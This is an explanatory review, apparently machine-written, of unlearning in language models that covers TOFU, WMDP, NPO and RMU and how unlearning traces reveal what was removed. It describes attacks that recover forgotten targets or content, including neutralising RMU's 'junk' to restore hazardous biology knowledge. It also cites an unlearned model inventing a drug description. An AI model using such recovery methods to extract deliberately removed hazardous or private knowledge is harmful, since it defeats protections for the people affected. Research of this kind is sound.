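# Detectable traces of unlearning in language models and what they reveal about the removed content

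## What unlearning does to a model and what an observer could learn from it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen knowledge or data. In large language models, this is usually done with a short extra round of training after the main one. Most research examines how well the removal works, but studies from 2025 and 2026 raise a different concern. Unlearning can leave an unlearning trace, meaning any measurable sign of the change in a model's answers, internal computations or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the trace can indicate what the developer wanted to remove.

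For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One question is about the genre in which an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, mostly writes, and the answer is historical fiction. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on all 200 authors (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specific dataset). Because the authors don't exist, the researchers knew the models had learned the facts about them from this training. Suppose the developer of such a model now has to make it forget Montenegro. The 20 question-answer pairs about Montenegro are the forget set, the pairs about the other authors are the retain set, and the model before the removal is the original model.

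### Why developers unlearn, and what they are aiming for

Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather chatbots did not answer questions about them. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand deletion of their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent or the holder processed the data unlawfully. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) count this right among the main reasons to expect demand for unlearning.

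Copyright is another reason for unlearning. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B, a small model whose weights Meta had published. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. They argue that users can get around a model's trained refusals with adversarial prompts, but that a model can't reveal knowledge it lacks, however it is prompted. They also suggest that developers serve the unlearned model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved researchers, so two versions of the same model would be in use at once.

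The obvious way to make a model forget Montenegro is exact unlearning, which means training a new model without the 20 pairs. For TOFU this takes little compute, since it only repeats a small fine-tuning run. Retraining takes far more when the model learned the content in its main training. Eldan and Russinovich put the training of Llama-2-7B at more than 184,000 GPU-hours, compared with about one for their own fine-tuning. So developers mostly use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to imitate the retrained model, ideally so closely that nobody could tell the two apart.

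If someone asked the retrained model about Montenegro's genre, it would probably not say "I don't know". In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked several versions of Llama-2-7B for the date of a contract between two invented companies. The retrained version, which had never seen the contract, gave a wrong date. Shen and colleagues nevertheless describe the ideal retrained model as one that openly states its inability to answer, and they designed their method to produce such statements. They also observe that the latest models can admit ignorance when a question concerns something fictitious, so the way a model responds about content it never learned presumably varies from one model to the next. A developer who trains every model to decline politely may therefore be imitating behavior that some retrained models would not show.

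### How the methods work

Most of the methods below minimise a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss changes how the model responds to questions about Montenegro. The retain loss, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps its behaviour steady on questions about the other authors. Maini and colleagues found that methods with a retain term did better than methods without one.

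There is also a theoretical reason to want retained data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that a procedure which sees only the trained model and the data to forget cannot always match retraining. For example, a learner might store only the smallest positive example in its data. If two datasets share that example but differ in the next smallest, the learner ends up identical on both. Retraining without the shared example would give a different result for each dataset, but the unlearning procedure receives the same input both times and cannot tell which result to produce. Language models store far more than one data point, so the example does not carry over directly, but it shows how ordinary training can discard the information needed for a later deletion.

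#### Pushing the true answer down

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let a subscript 0 mark the original model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set $D_f$. Training normally raises the log-probability of the right answer, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

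This lowers the probability of "historical fiction" without specifying a replacement. It can also continue without limit, because the logarithm of a probability can always fall further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the updates stay roughly the same size even after the answer is gone, so each further step does more damage. They call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

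Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$. A similar method penalises the model for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities on retained data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Neither addition reliably keeps the model's output coherent. After two passes of the KL version, Maini and colleagues asked a model about the career plans of another invented author, Raven Marais, and its answer trailed off into "running running running".

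Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the repair that Zhang and colleagues propose. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. In words, the loss compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model, and it flattens out once the answer has become much less likely. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

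$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models agree and $W$ is 1, so NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the probability of "historical fiction" falls, $W$ automatically shrinks the updates. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. In the simpler case of logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term produced fluent sentences in the usual template with the wrong details filled in. For Montenegro, the output might be a confident statement that the author writes romance.

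#### Scrambling the internal representation

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answer alone and works on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. With $h(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, the loss in Ren and colleagues' notation (slightly adapted) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

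Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $D_r$ is the retain set. Text about Montenegro now produces activations close to $cu$ at that layer regardless of its content, so the later layers receive little information about it. Text about other authors should produce the same activations as before.

RMU was developed from CUT, an earlier method in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper. CUT calculated its direction from the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice at a topic and one telling it that it is an expert. RMU uses a random direction instead.

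#### Training on substitute answers

Eldan and Russinovich started from an objection to reversed training. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict ordinary introductions. If training lowers the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend, "Hermione" becomes the most likely prediction. They wanted to replace each token with what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict.

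They estimated it in two ways and combined them. For one, they trained the model further on the novels, which made it more prone to Potter-specific completions, and then steered away from whatever that extra training had boosted. With $v$ for the vector of scores over possible next tokens,

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}}\big),$$

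where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so that only tokens whose scores rose lose anything. For the other, they had GPT-4 draw up a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books, with a bland stand-in for each ("Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts), ran the translated text through the original model and noted what it predicted. The last step was to fine-tune the model to give these generic predictions after the *untranslated* text.

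The resulting model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with a talking cat and a dragon, and its scores on common benchmarks barely changed. The same method would replace Montenegro's name with an ordinary one, record what the model predicts for that person's genre, and train it to make the same prediction for Montenegro.

#### Training to refuse

A developer can also train the model to decline. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of about 100 variants of "I don't know" and trained on those pairs together with the retain set. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training models on human preferences, does something similar with pairs of answers. For each question $x$ it takes a preferred answer $y_w$, here the refusal, and a dispreferred one $y_l$, here the truth, and minimises

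$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the original model and the truth loses it. Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by dropping the $y_w$ term. They also note that refusal training tends to overshoot, with models pleading ignorance on common-sense questions.

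LUNAR, the method of Shen and colleagues, gets refusals by moving activations. It collects prompts that the original model already declines, such as questions about imaginary countries, and computes the average activation $a$ on those prompts minus the average on the forget set. Call that difference $r$. In the compact form that *TULIP* (2026) gives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)-c\,r\big\|_2+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|a_\theta(x)-a_0(x)\big\|_2.$$

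LUNAR shifts activations on Montenegro questions by $c\,r$, into the region where the model normally responds that it cannot answer, and leaves other activations unchanged. It usually trains a single weight matrix in a middle layer. When asked about the contract between the invented companies, the DPO model replied, "I'm not sure what you're asking." The LUNAR model named both companies and replied that it could not determine the date, which is a better answer for a user but also a rather conspicuous sign of unlearning.

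Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU, substitute answers and refusal training as methods intended to suppress it. But they report growing evidence that the gradient-ascent family also mostly suppresses knowledge. If so, Montenegro's genre may still be stored in the weights after unlearning with any of these methods.

### The test sets

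Five test sets come up again and again in this literature.

- TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, asks for the removal of 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 invented authors.
- RWKU, which Jin, Cao and colleagues published in 2024, tests the unlearning of real-world knowledge.
- MUSE, which Shi, Lee and colleagues published the same year, evaluates an unlearned model in six ways.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that lies close to hazardous material in biology, chemistry and computer security; the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions.
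- MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and researchers use it to check what the model still knows.

TOFU's main measure is already a test for traces of unlearning. For each forgotten question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true answer, after adjusting for length. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from a model that never saw the forget set, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether two samples could come from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable. When they removed 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, none of their four baseline methods achieved a p-value above 0.05.

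NPO did better. Zhang and colleagues report p-values above 0.05 when it was used to unlearn 1%, 5% and, with a retain term, 10% of the authors. Passing the test means only that one statistic on one set of questions showed no significant difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The test also requires the forget set and the retrained model, which an outside observer would not normally have.

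Researchers usually evaluate the unlearning of hazardous knowledge with WMDP and MMLU scores together, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does so. CUT, an early method from Li and colleagues, lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The model's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy fell steeply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed topics.

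### Three things an observer may want to know

Someone who comes across the model after the developer has made it unlearn Montenegro might ask whether the model has undergone unlearning, what the target was, or what the removed material contained. A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

Detection does not require a target. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to 5% of the TOFU authors, scores also fell on the retained authors and, less sharply, on real ones. An observer could notice that kind of damage without ever typing Montenegro's name, and researchers have trained classifiers that recognise unlearned models from their answers to quite unrelated questions. The observer would then know that somebody had altered the model, with 200 authors and everything else in the world still on the list of suspects. (Damage alone is weak evidence, of course.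 Clumsy fine-tuning of any sort can cause it.)

An observer might work through a list of authors and find that the model answers questions about all of them except Montenegro, where it apologises. This is target leakage, because the observer has learned what someone chose to remove, though not Montenegro's genre. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. They ran NPO on PISTOL, a test set of invented companies and their contracts, until the models' answers to the forgotten questions shared no words with the true answers. They could still reconstruct 96% of the forgotten questions from the models' text alone.

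Identifying what a model has unlearned reveals little when the target is an invented novelist, but Au and colleagues describe cases where it reveals nearly everything. If a clinical assistant refuses to discuss one named patient in connection with HIV treatment, or a legal assistant won't answer questions about one company's acquisition of another, an observer can infer the suppressed answer from the refusal.

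Content leakage happens when the observer recovers the removed information itself, in this case "historical fiction". This can happen before the observer detects any unlearning. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, a model treated with one of the weaker methods still gave the true contract date, so a user could have read the supposedly forgotten fact without suspecting that anyone had tried to delete it.

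An observer who also holds the original model can already find Montenegro's genre by querying it. The unlearned model may give them a reason they previously lacked to ask about Montenegro rather than any of the other authors.

### What the observer can see

How much an observer can learn from an unlearned model depends on their access to it. Black-box access is limited to the model's responses, while white-box access also includes its weights and activations.

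| Access | What the observer can examine | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The written reply about Montenegro: a refusal, a wrong genre, gibberish | Any user of a chatbot |
| Token probabilities | Also how likely "historical fiction" is, even if the model never writes it | Customers of a service that returns probabilities |
| Weights of the unlearned model | Also the activations at every layer when the name appears, and the effect of further training | Anyone, if the model is open-weight (free to download) |
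| Weights of both models | Also the weight difference (unlearned minus original) and the change in activations on the same question | The developer, an auditor, or anyone if both are public |

Au and colleagues worked only with text. They suggest that token probabilities could make the target even easier to find, but they did not test this.

Access to the weights from both before and after unlearning is fairly common. Eldan and Russinovich put their Harry Potter model online, and Meta had already released the model they started from, so anyone could download both. Companies with private models also have reasons to keep old versions, and *TRACE* (2026) lists rollback, auditing, debugging and staged deployment. The same paper reports that someone with both versions can recover much of the removed text without knowing its subject beforehand.

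What an observer can learn also depends on prior knowledge, as well as access. The text-only attack of Au and colleagues started with retained questions, which provided candidate names and question forms to try them in. The forgotten names were among the candidates because the attack assumes that a person with information to hide also appears in material the developer kept. Someone who had never heard of Carmen Montenegro, and had no list containing that name, would have a much harder time finding the same refusal.

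## Telling from its outputs that a model has been unlearned

An observer who doesn't know what was removed from a model may still be able to tell that it has been unlearned. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to distinguish a model's responses before unlearning from its responses afterwards. They report accuracy above 90% even on questions unrelated to the removed material. Accuracy was nearly 100% for some combinations of model and method, but for one combination, a classifier reading the model's text did no better than chance.

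### How the test works

Chen and colleagues started from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion weights: Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They used two methods to remove the hazardous knowledge that the WMDP benchmark tests. RMU scrambles activations, and NPO lowers the probability of the true answer. They applied each method separately to each model, which produced eight unlearned models.

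They then gave both versions of each model the same prompts. Some were WMDP questions, which cover the removed topic. The rest were unrelated and came from MMLU, a general academic exam, and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat prompts.

On WMDP questions, the unlearned models often respond incoherently, so a classifier is hardly necessary. Chen and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. They had GPT-2, a small and much older model, score responses from Yi-34B before and after RMU. The two sets of scores clearly differed on the removed topic but almost coincided on unrelated questions. Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the study, gives an example of an unrelated question from MMLU, which asks which of several methods are spatial clustering algorithms. Both versions of Yi-34B correctly answered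 "All of the above" and added a sensible explanation, so a reader would have no reason to suspect unlearning.

The classifiers work on one response at a time. In the text version, LLM2Vec (a text encoder built from a language model) converts the response into a fixed-length vector, and a two-layer neural network uses that vector to predict whether the original or the unlearned model wrote the response. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

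The other version uses pre-logit activations, the vectors a model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. The model computes one for each token it writes, and Chen and colleagues combine them into a single vector per response, which they feed to a two-layer network. Collecting activations normally requires white-box access, but a service that returned the score of every possible token would expose almost as much, since those scores are a linear function of the pre-logit vector. Commercial services usually return scores for at most a few of the most likely tokens.

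### What the classifiers could detect

NPO was easy to detect from text alone. For Zephyr-7B, Paper Notes gives a detection accuracy of 99–100% on all three kinds of prompt. The summary attributes this to NPO damaging the model so broadly that its answers change even on unrelated subjects.

RMU is subtler. Wizwand, a website that tracks benchmark results, has copied the study's figures for RMU and text into *Unlearning Detection on WMDP*, *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* and *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat (test)*. They are percentages of responses that the classifier assigned to the right version of the model:

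| Model | WMDP (removed topic) | MMLU (unrelated) | UltraChat (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

If the observer has only text, the claim of more than 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts does not hold for RMU, except for Yi-34B on exam questions. It does hold for activations, where Paper Notes puts accuracy on unrelated prompts generally above 90%. For UltraChat, Wizwand's *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat* lists activation scores from 99.2% to 99.9% across the four models, apparently for RMU, since the NPO results are listed separately. Accuracy for Zephyr-7B rises from about chance to 99.2% when the classifier gets activations instead of text.

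The low figures in the table are less reassuring than they look, because each one describes a single response and an observer can ask as many questions as they like. Take LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, at 79%. If mistakes were independent from one question to the next, and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 11 responses would be right more than 98% of the time. For Zephyr-7B at 53.7%, about 500 questions would give 95%, provided that the small edge over guessing was not luck. On UltraChat the Zephyr classifier had essentially no edge, and more questions would not help. (The mistakes surely aren't fully independent, so the real numbers of questions would be higher.)

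Chen and colleagues also conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. On unrelated questions, RMU changed the text of the largest model, Yi-34B, enough to reveal the unlearning, but barely changed the text of the smallest, Zephyr-7B. However, unlearning was slightly harder to detect in the 14-billion-weight Qwen than in the 8-billion-weight LLaMA on both sets of unrelated prompts. On the removed topic, size made little difference. The evidence for a size effect in text therefore comes mainly from Yi-34B, and the four models also come from different developers, who trained them on different data. A better test would apply RMU to several sizes of model from one family and adjust each run so that the models forget equally well.

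### Why the classifier needs unrelated questions in training

The text classifiers behind these numbers learned from a mixture, half of it responses to WMDP questions and half responses to MMLU questions. Chen and colleagues tried leaving out the MMLU half. For LLaMA-3.1-8B after RMU, Paper Notes gives these accuracies:

| Training responses | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
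| WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |

A classifier trained only on answers about the removed topic can score well by detecting incoherence. Incoherence is a strong cue on WMDP questions, but it is absent from fluent answers to MMLU questions, such as one about clustering algorithms, so the classifier performs at about chance there. If the training data includes fluent answers from both the original and unlearned models, incoherence no longer separates all the examples, and the classifier has to learn a weaker pattern that does.

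The MMLU test questions were new to the classifier, but they were the same kind of question as half of its training data. UltraChat prompts were a different kind, so the classifier's 67.6% accuracy on them is the fairer estimate of how well it would do on whatever an observer asked. Accuracy was lower on UltraChat than on MMLU for all four models.

A more complex network made little difference. Chen and colleagues tried one with a residual connection (a shortcut that carries a layer's input past it), and accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B rose only to 81.2% on MMLU and 69.6% on UltraChat. Accuracy seems to be limited by how much RMU changes the text.

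### Where the trace sits

To find out what the activation classifiers were picking up, Chen and colleagues looked for the directions in which activations vary most. They collected activations on MMLU questions (3,000 of them for Yi-34B, according to Paper Notes) and stacked the vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$. After subtracting the average row, they computed the singular value decomposition

$$H = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

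The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The dot product of an activation $h$ with the first vector, $v_1$, is a single number, $h\cdot v_1$. Chen and colleagues plotted the distribution of this number in the original model and in the unlearned one. If one curve is shifted relative to the other, unlearning has moved the activations along their main direction of variation.

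With NPO the curves were visibly apart at the last layer. With RMU the shift appeared in earlier layers but not in the last. In Yi-34B it appeared at layer 13, in the down-projection, a weight matrix at the end of each layer's feed-forward block. Paper Notes also reports traces in layers 14 and 15. This fits the two losses, since NPO's acts on output probabilities and RMU's on activations at a middle layer. Chen and colleagues found RMU's shift in the places that RMU modifies directly.

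*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of its unlearned version on the same inputs, layer by layer. It reports that similarity was very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply, which is closer to the NPO pattern than to the RMU pattern. An observer who checks only one layer could therefore miss a trace that is clear in another.

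For RMU, a classifier that uses only last-layer activations is right 99% of the time, even though the last layer shows no shift along the main direction. To explain this, Chen and colleagues used supervised UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together. The last-layer activations of the original and unlearned Zephyr-7B fell into separate groups, and they conclude that the trace lies on a low-dimensional, nonlinear surface. The picture alone is weak evidence for that, because supervised UMAP uses the labels to arrange the points and can pull apart groups that barely differ. The classifier's accuracy on new questions is much better evidence that a difference exists.

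The difference need not be nonlinear either. Many tiny linear shifts would also go unnoticed along $v_1$ and still add up. Suppose unlearning moves each of $d$ coordinates by $\delta$ standard deviations, and the coordinates vary independently. The best classifier then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{d}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Activations in Zephyr-7B have 4,096 coordinates. With a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each, any one coordinate would give an accuracy of 51%, and all of them together would give about 95%. Real coordinates are correlated, so this is only an illustration.

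A model's activations before and after unlearning can be nearly identical overall and still reveal which version produced them, if the small difference is consistent from one question to the next. This helps reconcile the study with *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which seems to contradict it. That paper compared activations before and after a single round of unlearning and found overall similarity scores close to 1.0 (identical) at nearly every layer.

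### Using a classifier on a different model

All the accuracies so far come from classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same pair of models, using new questions for the test. An observer studying a chatbot whose original version is private would have to train a classifier on another pair, perhaps an open model and a copy they had unlearned themselves, and hope that it also worked on the chatbot.

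Chen and colleagues tried this for RMU, using activations, and their conference poster describes the outcome as "strong generalization". Paper Notes is more reserved, reporting that classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi transferred reasonably well, but that the one trained on LLaMA-3.1-8B transferred poorly, probably because it relied on features specific to that model. In Chen and colleagues' results, the best score on each target model was between 99.5% and 99.9%, but these scores are weak evidence of transfer because they presumably come from the classifier trained on the target itself.

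A classifier trained on one pair could succeed by memorising quirks of those two models, but one that also works on a model from another developer must have found something that RMU does to both. The successful transfers don't show whether *only* unlearning has this effect.

### Would ordinary fine-tuning set it off?

Developers often fine-tune models for coding or customer service, train them to be politer, or store their weights at lower precision to save memory. A useful detector should give a negative result on models changed only in these ways. Chen and colleagues' poster compares original models with unlearned ones, and neither the poster nor Paper Notes' fairly detailed summary mentions a control with ordinary fine-tuning. Without one, it is hard to know whether the classifiers detect unlearning or just any further training.

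The gap matters most for open-weight models, whose activations are easiest to get. If the model that a suspect model came from is also open-weight, an observer can compare the two files and see that they differ, without using a classifier. A test on only original and unlearned models can't show whether the alteration was unlearning or something more routine.

False alarms seem likely, at least for NPO, because clumsy fine-tuning can also degrade a model in general. Text classifiers have another weakness, since a model's style is among the first things fine-tuning changes.

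For RMU the answer is less obvious. In the simplest case, a classifier measures how far an activation lies along $\Delta$, the average shift that unlearning caused, and draws its line halfway. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning causes a shift $\Delta'$ at an angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$. The classifier will label most of the fine-tuned model's responses "unlearned" when

$$\cos\theta > \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{2\,\lVert\Delta'\rVert}.$$

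If fine-tuning moved the activations ten times as far as RMU did, a cosine of 0.05 would be enough to cross the line, so the two directions could be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a random shift would seldom cross it. But fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random. Both kinds of training might make answers shorter or less certain, for example, and a modest overlap of that kind would be enough. The direction of the effect is hard to predict from theory, but the experiment would not be difficult to run.

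Such an experiment would need to train the classifier on some altered models and test it on models it has never encountered, including many that were never unlearned. Rupa and Andy (2026) take a comparable precaution in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* when they look for signs of memorised text inside models. They train a probe (a small classifier on activations) on some text sequences and test it on sequences they left out. The most informative control might be a model trained for the same number of steps as the RMU model, in the same layers, but with an ordinary training objective. If the classifier flagged that model too, it would be detecting edits to those layers rather than unlearning.

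Asking more questions does not solve the problem, because a majority vote removes only errors that vary from one question to the next. If a harmlessly fine-tuned model resembles an unlearned one, it does so on most questions, and the vote will make the wrong answer look more certain.

### What a positive result would mean

False alarms matter so much because most models have probably never undergone unlearning. In the study, original and unlearned versions were about equally represented, so a classifier with 95% accuracy was right in about 95% of the cases it labeled "unlearned". Unlearned models are probably much rarer in a public repository, so at the same error rates, a larger share of those labels would be wrong.

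Suppose that 1 model in 100 has undergone unlearning. (The figure is invented, and so is the detector.) The detector flags 95% of unlearned models, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 are unlearned, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Of the 590 flagged models, 95 are unlearned, so a positive result is right about 16% of the time. In general, with sensitivity $s$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of unlearned models,

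$$P(\text{unlearned}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

A positive result would be right half the time only if the false-alarm rate fell to just under 1%, and nine times in ten only if it fell to about 0.1%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help.

A positive result still raises the probability that a model has been unlearned from 1% to 16%, which could be enough to justify a closer look at a few hundred models out of ten thousand. An observer often knows more than the base rate. If a developer has said that it removes personal data on request, the starting probability for its models might be 50%, and a positive result would then be right 95% of the time.

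Chen and colleagues' study can't yet provide a reliable estimate of $f$. It includes only four models that never underwent unlearning, all of which also supplied training data. Testing thousands more responses from those four wouldn't solve the problem, because the sample size is the number of models. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1%, a researcher would have to run it on about 300 different models without unlearning and see no false alarms.

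### From the altered model to the forgotten question

Once observers are confident that a model has undergone unlearning, they will want to know what it forgot. Chen and colleagues extended their study in this direction. Here the model is fixed and the task is to decide whether a given question belongs to the forget set. Instead of training on whole responses, they used statistics of the model's output. One was entropy,

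$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to possible next token $i$. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, as one would expect if RMU has scrambled the information that the later layers need. Another was Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. According to Paper Notes, these statistics identified forgotten data with more than 70% accuracy.

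That is well below the accuracy for detecting unlearning itself, and the observer must already have the right question to test. Still, it would let someone with a long list of candidate topics rank the likelier ones first. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar concern, that an adversary may be able to infer the target of unlearning even when no knowledge of it remains.

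How easily the removed content can be identified depends on the unlearning method, and the methods that are easiest to detect may reveal the least about what was removed. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, evaluated eleven unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors. In their leakage test, an attacker who can only query the deployed model compares its responses about the forgotten authors with its responses to generic or synthetic material. RMU failed the test. NPO passed, although in Chen and colleagues' experiments it was the method that could be detected from the model's text almost every time.

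A likely explanation is that the two studies make different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compare a model with its version before unlearning, and NPO changes the model's answers on every subject. Tiwary and colleagues compare subjects within the same model. They also found that NPO badly damaged performance on the authors the model was supposed to retain, so a strange answer about Montenegro would not stand out. RMU leaves most other answers alone, so the change is harder to notice in ordinary conversation, but the unlearned author is easier to identify once someone asks about that author.

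## Gibberish and refusals as signs of the removed topic

An unlearned model's replies about Carmen Montenegro depend mostly on the loss its developer used. After RMU the reply may be noise, after refusal training it is a variant of "I don't know", and after training on substitute answers it is an ordinary sentence with the wrong genre. If the model still answers normally about other authors, noise or a refusal singles Montenegro out. Au and colleagues built a search on this contrast. Using only a model's written replies, they identified the forgotten person or pair of companies in every run with only one target.

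### Noise from RMU

RMU trains the activations at one layer towards a fixed vector $cu$, whatever the forgotten text is about. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what this does to the reply. Suppose the training succeeds up to a small random error $\epsilon$, so that a question about Montenegro produces the activation $cu+\epsilon$. Let $g$ stand for everything the later layers compute, $J$ for its matrix of derivatives at $cu$, and $W$ for the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The scores are then approximately

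$$W g(cu) + W J \epsilon.$$

The term $Wg(cu)$ is the same for every forgotten question, and $WJ\epsilon$ is random. Neither carries any information about Montenegro, so the model has no basis for choosing its next word. Dang and colleagues conclude that it will have little confidence in any token and will write wrong or nonsensical text. The formula also suggests that the nonsense should look similar across forgotten questions, because the constant term favours the same tokens each time.

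In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note based on a few days' work, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the internals of Zephyr-7B with those of a version that Li and colleagues had released after using RMU to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security. When asked about either subject, the RMU version's replies broke down into the word "The" and long runs of blank lines.

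On prompts about a targeted subject, the RMU model's activation vectors diverged sharply from the original model's at the layer that RMU's loss targets, and suddenly became much longer there. Arditi and Chughtai interpret this to mean that the RMU model adds a large random vector, which they call "junk", on these prompts and otherwise behaves as before.

When they then stopped the model from adding the junk, it wrote coherent sentences again, although its answers still differed from the original model's. On the WMDP questions, it regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost to RMU in biology and about 45% in computer security. They therefore divide RMU's forgetting into a shallow part, which is the junk covering up knowledge the model still has, and a deep part, which is whatever keeps the remaining knowledge out of reach once the junk is gone. They guess that RMU repurposes neurons that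 used to contribute knowledge of the subject, so that these neurons now produce junk instead. Preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

On this account, the gibberish comes from the shallow part, and a model with only the deep part would write fluent text and be much harder to spot.

RMU doesn't always produce gibberish either. When Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, asked an RMU model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the model made up a description of it. In their test of about 1,200 WMDP biology questions, the original model refused 1.9% and the RMU model 1.4%, so an observer looking only for refusals would have missed the unlearning.

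### Repetition from gradient ascent and NPO

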